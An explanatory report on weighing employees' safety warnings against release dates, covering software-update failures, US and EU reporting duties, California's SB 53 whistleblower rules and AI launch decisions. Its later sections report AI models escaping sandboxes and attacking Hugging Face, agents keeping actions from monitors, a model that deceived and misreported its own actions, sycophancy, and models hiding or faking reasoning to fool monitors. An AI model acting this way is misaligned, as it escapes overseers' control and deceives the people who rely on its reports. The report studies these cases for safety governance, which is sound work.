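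Converting the money into injuries and adding everything together is no better. Drivers suffer the injuries and shareholders lose the revenue, so a single total would hide that one group is accepting a loss on behalf of the other. It would also hide how much money was treated as equal to one injury.

Listing money in a separate column from injuries shows how much the company would pay to prevent each injury. Suppose the headlight patch ships with a new paid feature, and each day of delay costs the carmaker $3 million. A one-day hold prevents about 32 injuries on average, after subtracting the two that the old fault would cause that day. The company would therefore pay about $95,000 for each injury it avoids. An executive who refuses to pay that should have to sign a record of the refusal.

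Writing down the cost of a hold can also help the people who want to launch. If a hold would cost $50 million and prevent 0.01 injuries on average, that is $5 billion per injury prevented, and few people would support it. The company could probably prevent far more injuries by spending the money elsewhere.

A new product needs the separate column. Delaying a chatbot that doesn't fix an existing danger injures nobody. The rule divides by the harm from delay, which is zero here, so even the slightest risk would justify holding the chatbot forever. The sensible response is to write down what users would miss and what the company would lose, then decide openly how much risk to accept to avoid those losses. Competitive pressure belongs in the same column. A rival launching first is a loss to the company, and it's a safety argument only if somebody can explain how the rival's launch would hurt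 people.

### When the numbers mislead

Few companies have records like the carmaker's in this example. An AI developer may have released only a handful of models like the one in dispute. The reviewer can still calculate how likely the danger must be to justify a delay. If the fault would lead to 200 injuries and each day of delay to two, a one-day hold is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1%. The reviewer therefore needs to decide only whether anyone can honestly put the chance of a brake fault below 1%, not whether it is 5% or 30%.

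It also helps to try several values for the share of patches that are dangerous. If one patch in 300 is dangerous instead of one in 100, a warning from the careful engineers justifies a delay of up to about 6 days. If one in 20 is dangerous, the limit is about 51 days. Testing the brakes overnight is justified at any of these values. The choice of value matters only for a long hold, and the company will know more by the time it has to decide on that.

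Catastrophic harm is a more serious problem for the method. Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million people. On average that is 10 deaths, the same as a patch that is certain to kill 10, but most people would regard the two decisions very differently. Society could not recover from 10 million deaths as it does from a bad patch. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance for a model unlike any before it, so a reviewer's estimate is mostly a guess. If the true figure is one in 10,000, the average rises to 1,000 deaths.

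For dangers of that size, it seems better to decide in advance what evidence every release must have, and to hold any release that lacks it. A warning then matters if it shows that some of the evidence is missing or wrong, and the employee doesn't have to prove that the catastrophe is likely. Delay can also be catastrophic, for instance if the update fixes a flaw that could let someone steal a dangerous model. In that case the existing danger needs the same scrutiny, and a temporary safeguard such as taking the old version offline may be safer than either releasing or delaying the update.

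The risk of irreversible harm, such as from publishing a dangerous model's weights, is another reason to wait longer than the rule suggests. This argument is weaker for the headlight patch, because injuries to drivers during a hold are irreversible too.

Several tests can also miss the same problem, just as several people reviewing the same safety case can, so passing three tests may be little better than passing one.

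The security company CrowdStrike discovered a blind spot of this kind in July 2024. Its Falcon program runs deep inside Windows and uses frequently updated rules to detect attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of rule introduced that February had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch passed every check:

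- In the automated tests, the rules had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning "match anything", so the program never looked for the missing value.
- A stress test used a rule that matched any value, and it passed too.
- Several live updates worked because they also had a wildcard in that field.
- A separate validator checked new rules on the expectation that the program would receive 21 values.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in the 21st field. The program tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. One test with a specific value in that field would have exposed the fault, but running the old tests ten more times would not have.

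An employee's warning is most valuable when it rests on something the official tests did not examine. When several employees are worried, the reviewer should ask how each of them came to be worried, because warnings from ten engineers who have all read the same log are closer to one warning than to ten.

### What staging and rollback can do

If a bench test can find the brake fault, the company should run it before sending the patch to any drivers. In the worked example, a one-day hold for a perfect test results in two injuries. Sending the patch to 10% of cars for a day instead would lead to about five on average, even if the fault appeared in time to stop the rollout. A staged release is still far better than releasing to everyone, which would lead to about 34 injuries, and it is most useful for faults that appear only in real use. The next two cases show how much a company can limit the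 damage from a fault that its tests missed, though neither is known to have involved an employee's warning.

CrowdStrike did not stage its update, and by the time the company withdrew it 78 minutes after release, more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those devices first and watched them for an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed. The delay would probably have done customers little harm, because the update was a routine one to gather data on possible new methods of attack, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

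Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not received it but did not repair the ones that had. Many could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that just over 97% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online on 24 July, five days later, and about 99% on 29 July. The company now sends these updates to successively larger groups, pausing to observe after each, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

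Jeep's faulty update reached far fewer people but put them in more immediate danger. On Friday 10 October 2025, the company offered owners of its 4xe plug-in hybrids an update that made some Wranglers lose power while moving. One owner, quoted in Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update*, was driving at 70 mph on an interstate when the car shut off. Jeep cancelled the update, and on Saturday evening it began restoring the previous version automatically (Bell, *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, 2025).

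The rollback was quick, but an owner had to leave the car switched on for at least ten minutes somewhere with good mobile coverage, which a stranded driver might not have had. Bell also noted that the problems emerged outside normal working hours and that some dealers did not know the update was responsible. A company with doubts about a release could easily reduce the risk of problems emerging out of hours by launching on a Tuesday morning.

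Jeep's parent company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, that 24,238 Wranglers might be affected. As of 15 October, the company knew of no accidents or injuries, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). Many drivers had lost power, so this was partly luck.

Rollback was an easy choice for Jeep because the old software seems to have been safe. The Drive reported that it was a routine update to the telematics system, which connects the car to the mobile network. The headlight patch replaces software known to be dangerous, so being able to roll back helps less and testing beforehand matters more.

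Tesla faced a milder version of this problem in October 2021, after it sent a test version of its driver-assistance software to 11,704 cars late on a Saturday. The next morning, customers reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it restored earlier software, switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or did both, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). Switching off emergency braking stopped the false alarms but removed protection against real collisions, so it was tolerable only for a short time.

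By that evening Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. By the end of the week all but 17 of the cars had it, and Tesla knew of no crashes. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said it was "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions" inside the company. He was probably right, and that is a good reason to release to a small group first, but it doesn't justify dismissing a warning from an employee who has already found a condition that the tests missed.

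All these faults became obvious within hours because a computer crashed or a car braked for no reason. Staging works much less well when the damage is slow or hard to see. A chatbot that gradually encourages a few users to stop taking their medicine may draw no complaints, and some of those users will be pleased with it. For staging to help in such cases, the developer has to decide in advance what to look for in the conversations and how many to read.

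### American duties to report and repair

The law sometimes limits how long a company can wait. American carmakers must notify NHTSA within five working days after they learn, or should have learned, of a safety defect. They must also repair it for free.

Tesla had tested the limits of this rule in late September 2021, shortly before its faulty October update. Without announcing a recall, it sent cars an update that helped Autopilot detect emergency vehicle lights in the dark. In a letter dated 12 October, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla to explain its technical or legal basis for not filing a recall notice. The agency stated that any manufacturer that sends an over-the-air update to reduce an unreasonable safety risk from a defect must also file a recall notice on time. Morris (2021) reported that, in the agency's view, delivering the repair over the internet made no difference. Philip Koopman,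 an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that NHTSA clearly wanted a recall, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*.

Tesla did file a report on the braking fault that emerged later that month. The first complaints arrived on Sunday 24 October, and Tesla filed on Friday 29 October, the fifth working day after them.

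The five-day limit applies only to the report. The headlight fault is presumably a safety defect, so the carmaker has to report it to NHTSA promptly, but it can do so while still testing the patch. Jeep's parent company filed its recall report on 17 October 2025 with the final remedy "under development". A launch manager who says the law requires build 212 to go out tomorrow is therefore probably mistaken, although the company could not go on testing for months.

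If the patch goes out and delays the brakes, regulators could use the engineer's written warning as evidence that the company should have known about the problem from the first day. That gives managers a good reason to investigate her warning, but also a reason to prefer that she not put it in writing. The company should therefore require a written record rather than leave the decision to managers.

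### The European rules on software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU, although motor vehicles have separate rules. It requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit) "without delay" and, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from updates that change what the product does (text reproduced by Springlex, 2024). If a company releases security repairs separately, an employee's objection to a new feature does not hold them up.

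These duties apply from 11 December 2027 (EU Monitor, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2024). But since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The law firm Freshfields explains that "actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that someone has used the weakness against a system without its owner's permission. An employee's theory that someone could do so does not meet this definition.

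The clock then runs quickly:

- The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, according to Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026).
- A fuller notification follows within 72 hours.
- For a vulnerability, the final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, as cyberresilienceact.eu explains.

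Manufacturers send all of these through one website, described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, which passes them to the national authorities.

The final deadline for a vulnerability depends on when a fix exists, so a company that holds a patch for another day of testing does not automatically miss it. But a long hold will be hard to reconcile with the "without delay" requirement once attackers are using the vulnerability. The company would then need to show that the extra testing was necessary, and its best evidence would be the record of the warning and the check it prompted.

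If a distributor, such as a shop, has reason to believe a product does not meet the security requirements, the Act also forbids it to sell the product until the manufacturer has fixed the problem (official text on EUR-Lex). The distributor does not have to prove that anyone has been harmed.

### Whether AI developers have a duty to fix

AI law has no general equivalent of the American vehicle recall. The closest rule is in the EU's AI Act, which will require the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules. That duty does not apply yet, and it will usually not cover an ordinary chatbot.

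The same Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and to report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. Since January 2026, California has required developers of such models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Neither law sets a deadline for fixing a chatbot that flatters people who have delusions or gives diabetics the wrong dose.

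The Cyber Resilience Act fills only part of this gap. It may cover an AI app that users install, but its repair duty applies only to weaknesses that attackers can exploit. The duty does not cover bad medical advice that a chatbot gives without an attacker's involvement, even if that advice hurts many people.

An AI developer that delays a safety update to its chatbot seldom misses a legal deadline, though people harmed in the meantime may be able to sue. Without a deadline, the company has time to investigate a warning, but it can also leave a known fault in use for months while it argues about the replacement. The reviewer should estimate the daily harm from the current version even when no regulator asks for it. If the launch manager claims that the law requires the update to go out tomorrow, the reviewer should ask which provision sets that deadline.

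## When launch dates prevailed over warnings at AI companies, and when they did not

AI developers rarely have a legal deadline for an update, so they can usually choose the release date and change it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, although some of its testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days and published an account of what had gone wrong.

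### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward during reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

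OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

- **Automated tests** of the model's personality and its skill at tasks such as maths and coding generally gave good results.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they mostly measured the harm a malicious user could do with the model. They also covered its answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- **A small user trial** gave some people the new version and recorded their ratings and habits. They seemed to like it.
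- **Hands-on testing** by experts in how the model should behave, which staff call "vibe checks", raised doubts. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off.

None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers did not name it as the problem with this update, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified withholding the update. It released the update because the users in the trial had liked the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

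The user trial could hardly have shown whether the testers were right. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then judged the training by counting thumbs-up ratings in the trial, so a model that flattered people would do well on both. A trial with ten times as many users would have had the same flaw and only made the company more confident. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the testers.

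The testers' remark was too vague to serve as a warning, because they identified no harm and proposed no check that could prove them wrong. But somebody could have asked them what felt off and had them compare a few hundred answers from the old and new versions without knowing which was which. That might have exposed the flattery in a day or two. Waiting would have done users very little harm, because the update did not fix anything dangerous.

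Nothing suggests that a launch date forced the decision. OpenAI mentions no deadline, and it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The case is better evidence that good metrics can outweigh experienced testers' unease than that schedules can. OpenAI also doesn't say how often updates that seem slightly off to its testers turn out to be harmless, so we can't tell from one bad outcome how much weight their impressions usually deserve.

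The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults.

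Some users therefore had the update for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update reached a fifth of them and led one in 100,000 of those to make a harmful decision, it hurt about 1,000 people. Both fractions are illustrative, as OpenAI gives no estimate of the harm.

OpenAI then announced several changes to how it approves updates:

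- Staff must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with deception, hallucination (stating false things as fact), reliability or personality can block it.
- The company commits to blocking a launch on qualitative signals, such as testers' impressions, even when the user trial looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who agree to give direct feedback.
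- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The commitment to act on qualitative signals matters most, because it would have reversed the April decision. But OpenAI did not say who decides whether testers' unease is strong enough to act on, so a tester still has to persuade somebody. Two months before the update, OpenAI had described its board committee's authority to delay major releases. That authority might not have helped, because an update that everyone expects to be subtle may never reach such a committee, although OpenAI has since concluded that no launch is small.

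Safety testing conflicted much more clearly with the launch date for the original GPT-4o. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for severe risks into one week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI representative said the launch had been stressful but that the company had not cut corners.

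### The warnings about test monitoring

Two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn them about poor monitoring of model tests months before OpenAI's models attacked another company, according to a September 2026 New York Times report published by DT Next. The executives cited the release schedule in response. Staff had also asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and they said the company dismissed their questions or acted on them too slowly.

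Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took reports of security problems seriously and had internal channels for them. He said it was improving its practices but recognised "a need to move faster" and had slowed some development. In his quoted remarks, he neither confirmed nor denied what the executives wrote about the schedule. The Times reporters saw messages from the exchange, but the claim that no new protections followed comes only from the employees. The newspaper disclosed in its report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

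Outsiders had similar trouble getting an answer. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, said that his team's report of a serious bug in ChatGPT stalled in the official programme until he contacted friends at OpenAI and its head of security, who were all responsive. OpenAI fixed the bug. A researcher without friends there might have waited much longer, and employees whom executives don't know may also find it harder to get a warning heard.

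In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox during a test of their hacking ability and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. There is only incomplete evidence that OpenAI's executives had ignored a warning of exactly this event.

Some of the evidence supports the employees. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, based on retrospective testing, it believed the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had adequate protections but had not applied them to this test, though they may not have been the ones the employees had asked for.

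METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

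Nobody has shown that the employees warned about this test, or that better monitoring would have stopped it in time. Staff did not stop the September training run quickly even after a prompt alert. Like Robbie Miller at Uber, the employees may have pointed to a weakness that contributed to an accident without predicting the accident.

Even so, the executives' reported answer was poor because it was only about the schedule. A better answer would have covered which tests had no monitoring, what a model could do during them, and how long extending the monitoring would take.

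### Releases and training that companies held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models after the attack, at some disadvantage to themselves. When the companies gave a specific cause for a delay, it was usually a test result or an incident.

The nearest counterpart to the GPT-4o update is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI dropped after its researchers raised concerns. The company had planned to release it in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported that it scored worse than the previous version in two safety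 evaluations. OpenAI cancelled the launch a day before its annual developer conference, a convenient occasion to present the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI used its deception evaluations mostly to track progress, not to block launches. Seventeen months later, deception was one reason it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The test results for that model supported the researchers' concerns, whereas in 2025 the results looked good and only the testers were uneasy. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will abandon a launch date over bad test results, but much weaker evidence that it would do so because a few testers were uneasy. It is also unclear whether the researchers had to argue for the cancellation or simply reported their results to managers who agreed.

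The original Astra had also fallen behind schedule earlier in the summer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra reached the critical level, but that the new safeguards were enough to release it with restricted access to its hacking skills.

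On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. It attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence about Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. It restarted its largest run on 28 August. In July, it had suspended staff access to another model, trained for long tasks, after internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

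The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some of them left their sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore removed flaws that a model could later have used.

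Anthropic's six-week delay is different because the company says no incident prompted it. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, from November 2026 to January 2027, as Mathur explained. Some reports, including CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), incorrectly describe this as a delayed release. Amodei said the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and security before starting pre-training, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

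CyberScoop also quotes Amodei on two delays more relevant to disputed releases. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough, and had limited internal use of one model while it continued testing. Amodei did not say whether employees' warnings contributed to any of these decisions.

| What the company held back | For how long | What prompted the delay | Part played by employees' warnings |
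|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release** | Several weeks | Internal tests of its hacking ability | Unknown |
| **OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release** | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack and the tests of Astra | Staff had warned about monitoring, but no link is public |
| **OpenAI: training of its most capable models** | 11 days | A model's unauthorised internet access | Unknown; automated monitoring raised the alert |
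| **OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra** | Release cancelled | Poor results in alignment tests | Researchers raised concerns during testing |
| **Anthropic: general release of new frontier models** | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Classifiers below its standard | Unknown |
| **Anthropic: pre-training of its next model** | At least six weeks | A decision to raise its standards | Unknown |

None of these accounts credits an employee's warning alone with stopping anything. They may understate what warnings achieved, because an employee's worry can lead to the test that later gets the credit. Staff can also influence such decisions without giving a specific warning. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused in August.

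### How a schedule affects the decision

Launch dates influence even managers who want a safe release. Once a company has announced a date, it has to explain a delay to customers and reporters, but not an on-time launch. A private date is easier to move. Companies can still resist the pressure of a public date. In July 2025, Altman indefinitely postponed OpenAI's open model, which had already been moved from early summer to the following week. He said that the company needed more safety tests and did not know how long they would take (The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes his post). The model came out that August, less than a month after he postponed it.

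A delay seems worse for a company when its rivals are also launching. If a competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half the lead. A rival's release can also change a company's own safety requirements. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. An employee who relies on a written requirement would therefore need to check whether it still applies.

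Revenue and investors add to the pressure to launch. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Freedman said that how long such efforts last would depend partly on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are safe.

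Investors do not always punish a delay. Anthropic's shares were up 8% on the day it announced its six-week postponement, shortly after it joined the stock market, according to a Financial Times figure in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). This is weak evidence, since the delay was short and other news may have moved the price that day, but it counts against a manager's claim that investors will never tolerate a hold.

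Many employees own shares too. If an engineer holds shares worth $2 million and a successful launch would raise their price by 5%, she stands to gain $100,000. A disaster could cost her far more, but it may be unlikely and years away, and she may have sold her shares by then. This incentive affects both the person deciding whether to speak up and the executive who hears her. It is hard to know how much it changes anyone's judgement, and some people will give up the money. Still, a rule that denies the reviewer a bonus for meeting the launch date should also cover shares the reviewer could sell soon afterwards.

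The metrics a launch team watches may influence its decisions as much as money does. OpenAI first attributed the GPT-4o failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Engagement is easier to count than harm because users click, rate and return within hours.

Suppose 10,000 people try an update. It earns 500 more thumbs-up than the old version, but it also persuades ten people to stop taking their medicine. The launch team will see the extra thumbs-up by the evening but may never hear about those ten people, some of whom probably gave a thumbs-up too. The company should show the results of any search for harm next to the ratings.

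### Whether waiting alone helps a less careful rival

Developers often argue that a careful company should not hold back alone. If it does, they say, competitors will still build equally capable models and attract its customers and researchers. The careful company will then have less money for safety research and less influence over the industry, so its caution could leave the world with more dangerous models.

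In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they cite the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for the shared standards they propose. InfoCom added that OpenAI had to choose without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

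The argument has some force, since a company that repeatedly paused for months while its competitors did not could lose its place among the leaders. But every developer can make the same argument, because each can regard itself as more careful than the others. If they all act on it, they will all release models they would have preferred to test for longer.

A company's lead makes the world safer only if the company uses it for safety. If the company drops its precautions whenever a competitor comes close, there is little reason to want it to win.

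Amodei has rejected the idea that safety requires building a model before others can build an unsafe one. His alternative, the "Race to the Top", means "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and then using market pressure to spread them. Some evidence is consistent with this kind of influence. OpenAI paused in August, Amodei called for a slower pace in September and Altman endorsed the call, and Anthropic delayed its own training in November. However, each company gave its own reasons, so they may have reached similar decisions independently. CyberScoop also reported that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not stand alone while competitors passed it by, so its restraint may not last if other developers don't follow.

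A law or an enforceable agreement would address the problem more directly, because every company it covered would have to wait. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training, internal deployment or release when the risk is unacceptable. That power would not extend to developers in other countries. Mathur reports that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week pause by every American company would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. People who consider the lead vital may object to losing that much of it, especially if pauses became frequent, while others would accept the loss in exchange for fewer dangerous models in the United States.

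For a single warning, though, the length of the delay matters more than the general argument against waiting alone. A one-day hold uses up about 1% of a three-month lead, so even a developer who accepts that argument can give a reviewer a night to read the evidence. Competition is a serious objection to holding back a frontier model for six months, but it could hardly have justified refusing to spend another two days on GPT-4o's personality.

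### Staff who doubt that some models can be released at all

By November 2026, some employees' objections went beyond particular launch dates. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

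The sources gave two technical reasons. First, during reinforcement learning, more capable models become better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety controls. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. If that is true, clean test results would become less reassuring as models improve, because a model that can recognise a test can behave well until it ends.

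Several employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety and no longer understood how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", citing the delay in pre-training.

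The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees, but the companies did not dispute in their replies that staff have them. The doubts are also too general to resolve by holding a release overnight. An employee could make them more testable by, for instance, asking colleagues to train a model to misbehave secretly and then measure how often the monitoring catches it. If the monitoring misses a third of the cases, she has a specific reason to oppose a release that relies on it.

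Mills describes a proposal to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and offer outsiders only limited access through products for fields such as science. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse and relieve the pressure of launch dates. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so Anthropic's spokesperson was right that keeping a model internal is not enough. If a company never plans to release its most dangerous model, employees who can only hold a release have no way to stop that model. They would need a similar power over training and internal deployment.

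## What the law protects

An employee who warns against a release or a training run may lose her job. Laws in California, New York and the European Union forbid employers from punishing some people who report danger. How much these laws help her depends on whom they cover, what she has to believe, whom she may tell, what her employer must do in response, and what she can recover if it punishes her.

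Legal protection can differ widely from one employee to another, as three hypothetical cases show. A safety evaluator at an AI developer thinks that a model due for release could help an amateur make a lethal virus and kill thousands of people. A product engineer at the same company expects that a patch will make its health chatbot recommend the wrong insulin dose to a few diabetics. A contractor who checks test results notices that the company has dropped a test that its managers had promised to run but that no law requires.

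### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its employee provisions apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

The Act covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The evaluator clearly qualifies. The engineer probably doesn't, even if she came across instructions for making the virus while testing her patch, because her job is to improve health answers. The contractor isn't covered, because legislators removed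 contractors from the bill shortly before the final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that this removal leaves outside auditors and red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, without protection.

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows either a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act.

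The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the Act doesn't specify how probable the harm must be, and the evaluator doesn't have to prove that it will happen.

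The engineer's warning would fall outside this definition even if she had badly underestimated the harm. Suppose the patch killed 60 diabetics over a year. The total would exceed 50 deaths, but each death would be a separate incident, and bad medical advice is not one of the three ways of causing harm that the definition covers.

A breach of the Act is often easier to show. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the company commits in its framework to an outside test before each release and then skips one, the evaluator can report that without showing that anyone would have died.

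This rule gives companies a reason to write "we may run this test where appropriate" instead of "we will run this test", because the weaker wording creates hardly any legal duty. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An employee who wants to rely on a promise should therefore check that it appears in the current framework, because a promise in a blog post or an internal memo may not count.

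The evaluator may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Telling her manager in the launch meeting is enough, so she doesn't have to find the formal channel first. The list does not include journalists or outside assessors.

All frontier developers must notify covered employees of these rights. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and the company's response, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. The Act therefore gives an OpenAI employee who reports a concern of this kind a deadline for hearing back, which the company's own policy doesn't. But a monthly update can come too late if the release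 is tomorrow, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

If the company dismisses the evaluator after her warning, she can sue. She has to show that the warning more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if other factors did too. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. While the case is pending, she can ask the court for a temporary order against the retaliation, which stays in force during an appeal. In deciding whether to grant it, the court has to consider whether her treatment would make her colleagues afraid to speak up. The Act allows an employee who wins to recover legal fees and does not limit her remedies under other state laws, but it sets no amount of damages.

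Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for people who are not covered employees. Section 1102.5 therefore protects the product engineer if she reports that the company skipped a test its framework promised, but it may not protect her if she reports only that her own patch will hurt people. To be sure of protection, she would need to identify a law the patch breaks, such as a consumer-protection rule, and she may not have time to ask a lawyer.

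From January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature anonymised yearly figures on the employee reports the office has reviewed. AI companies have published almost no comparable figures. But the Attorney General's figures will not include warnings that stayed inside a company, which are probably the majority.

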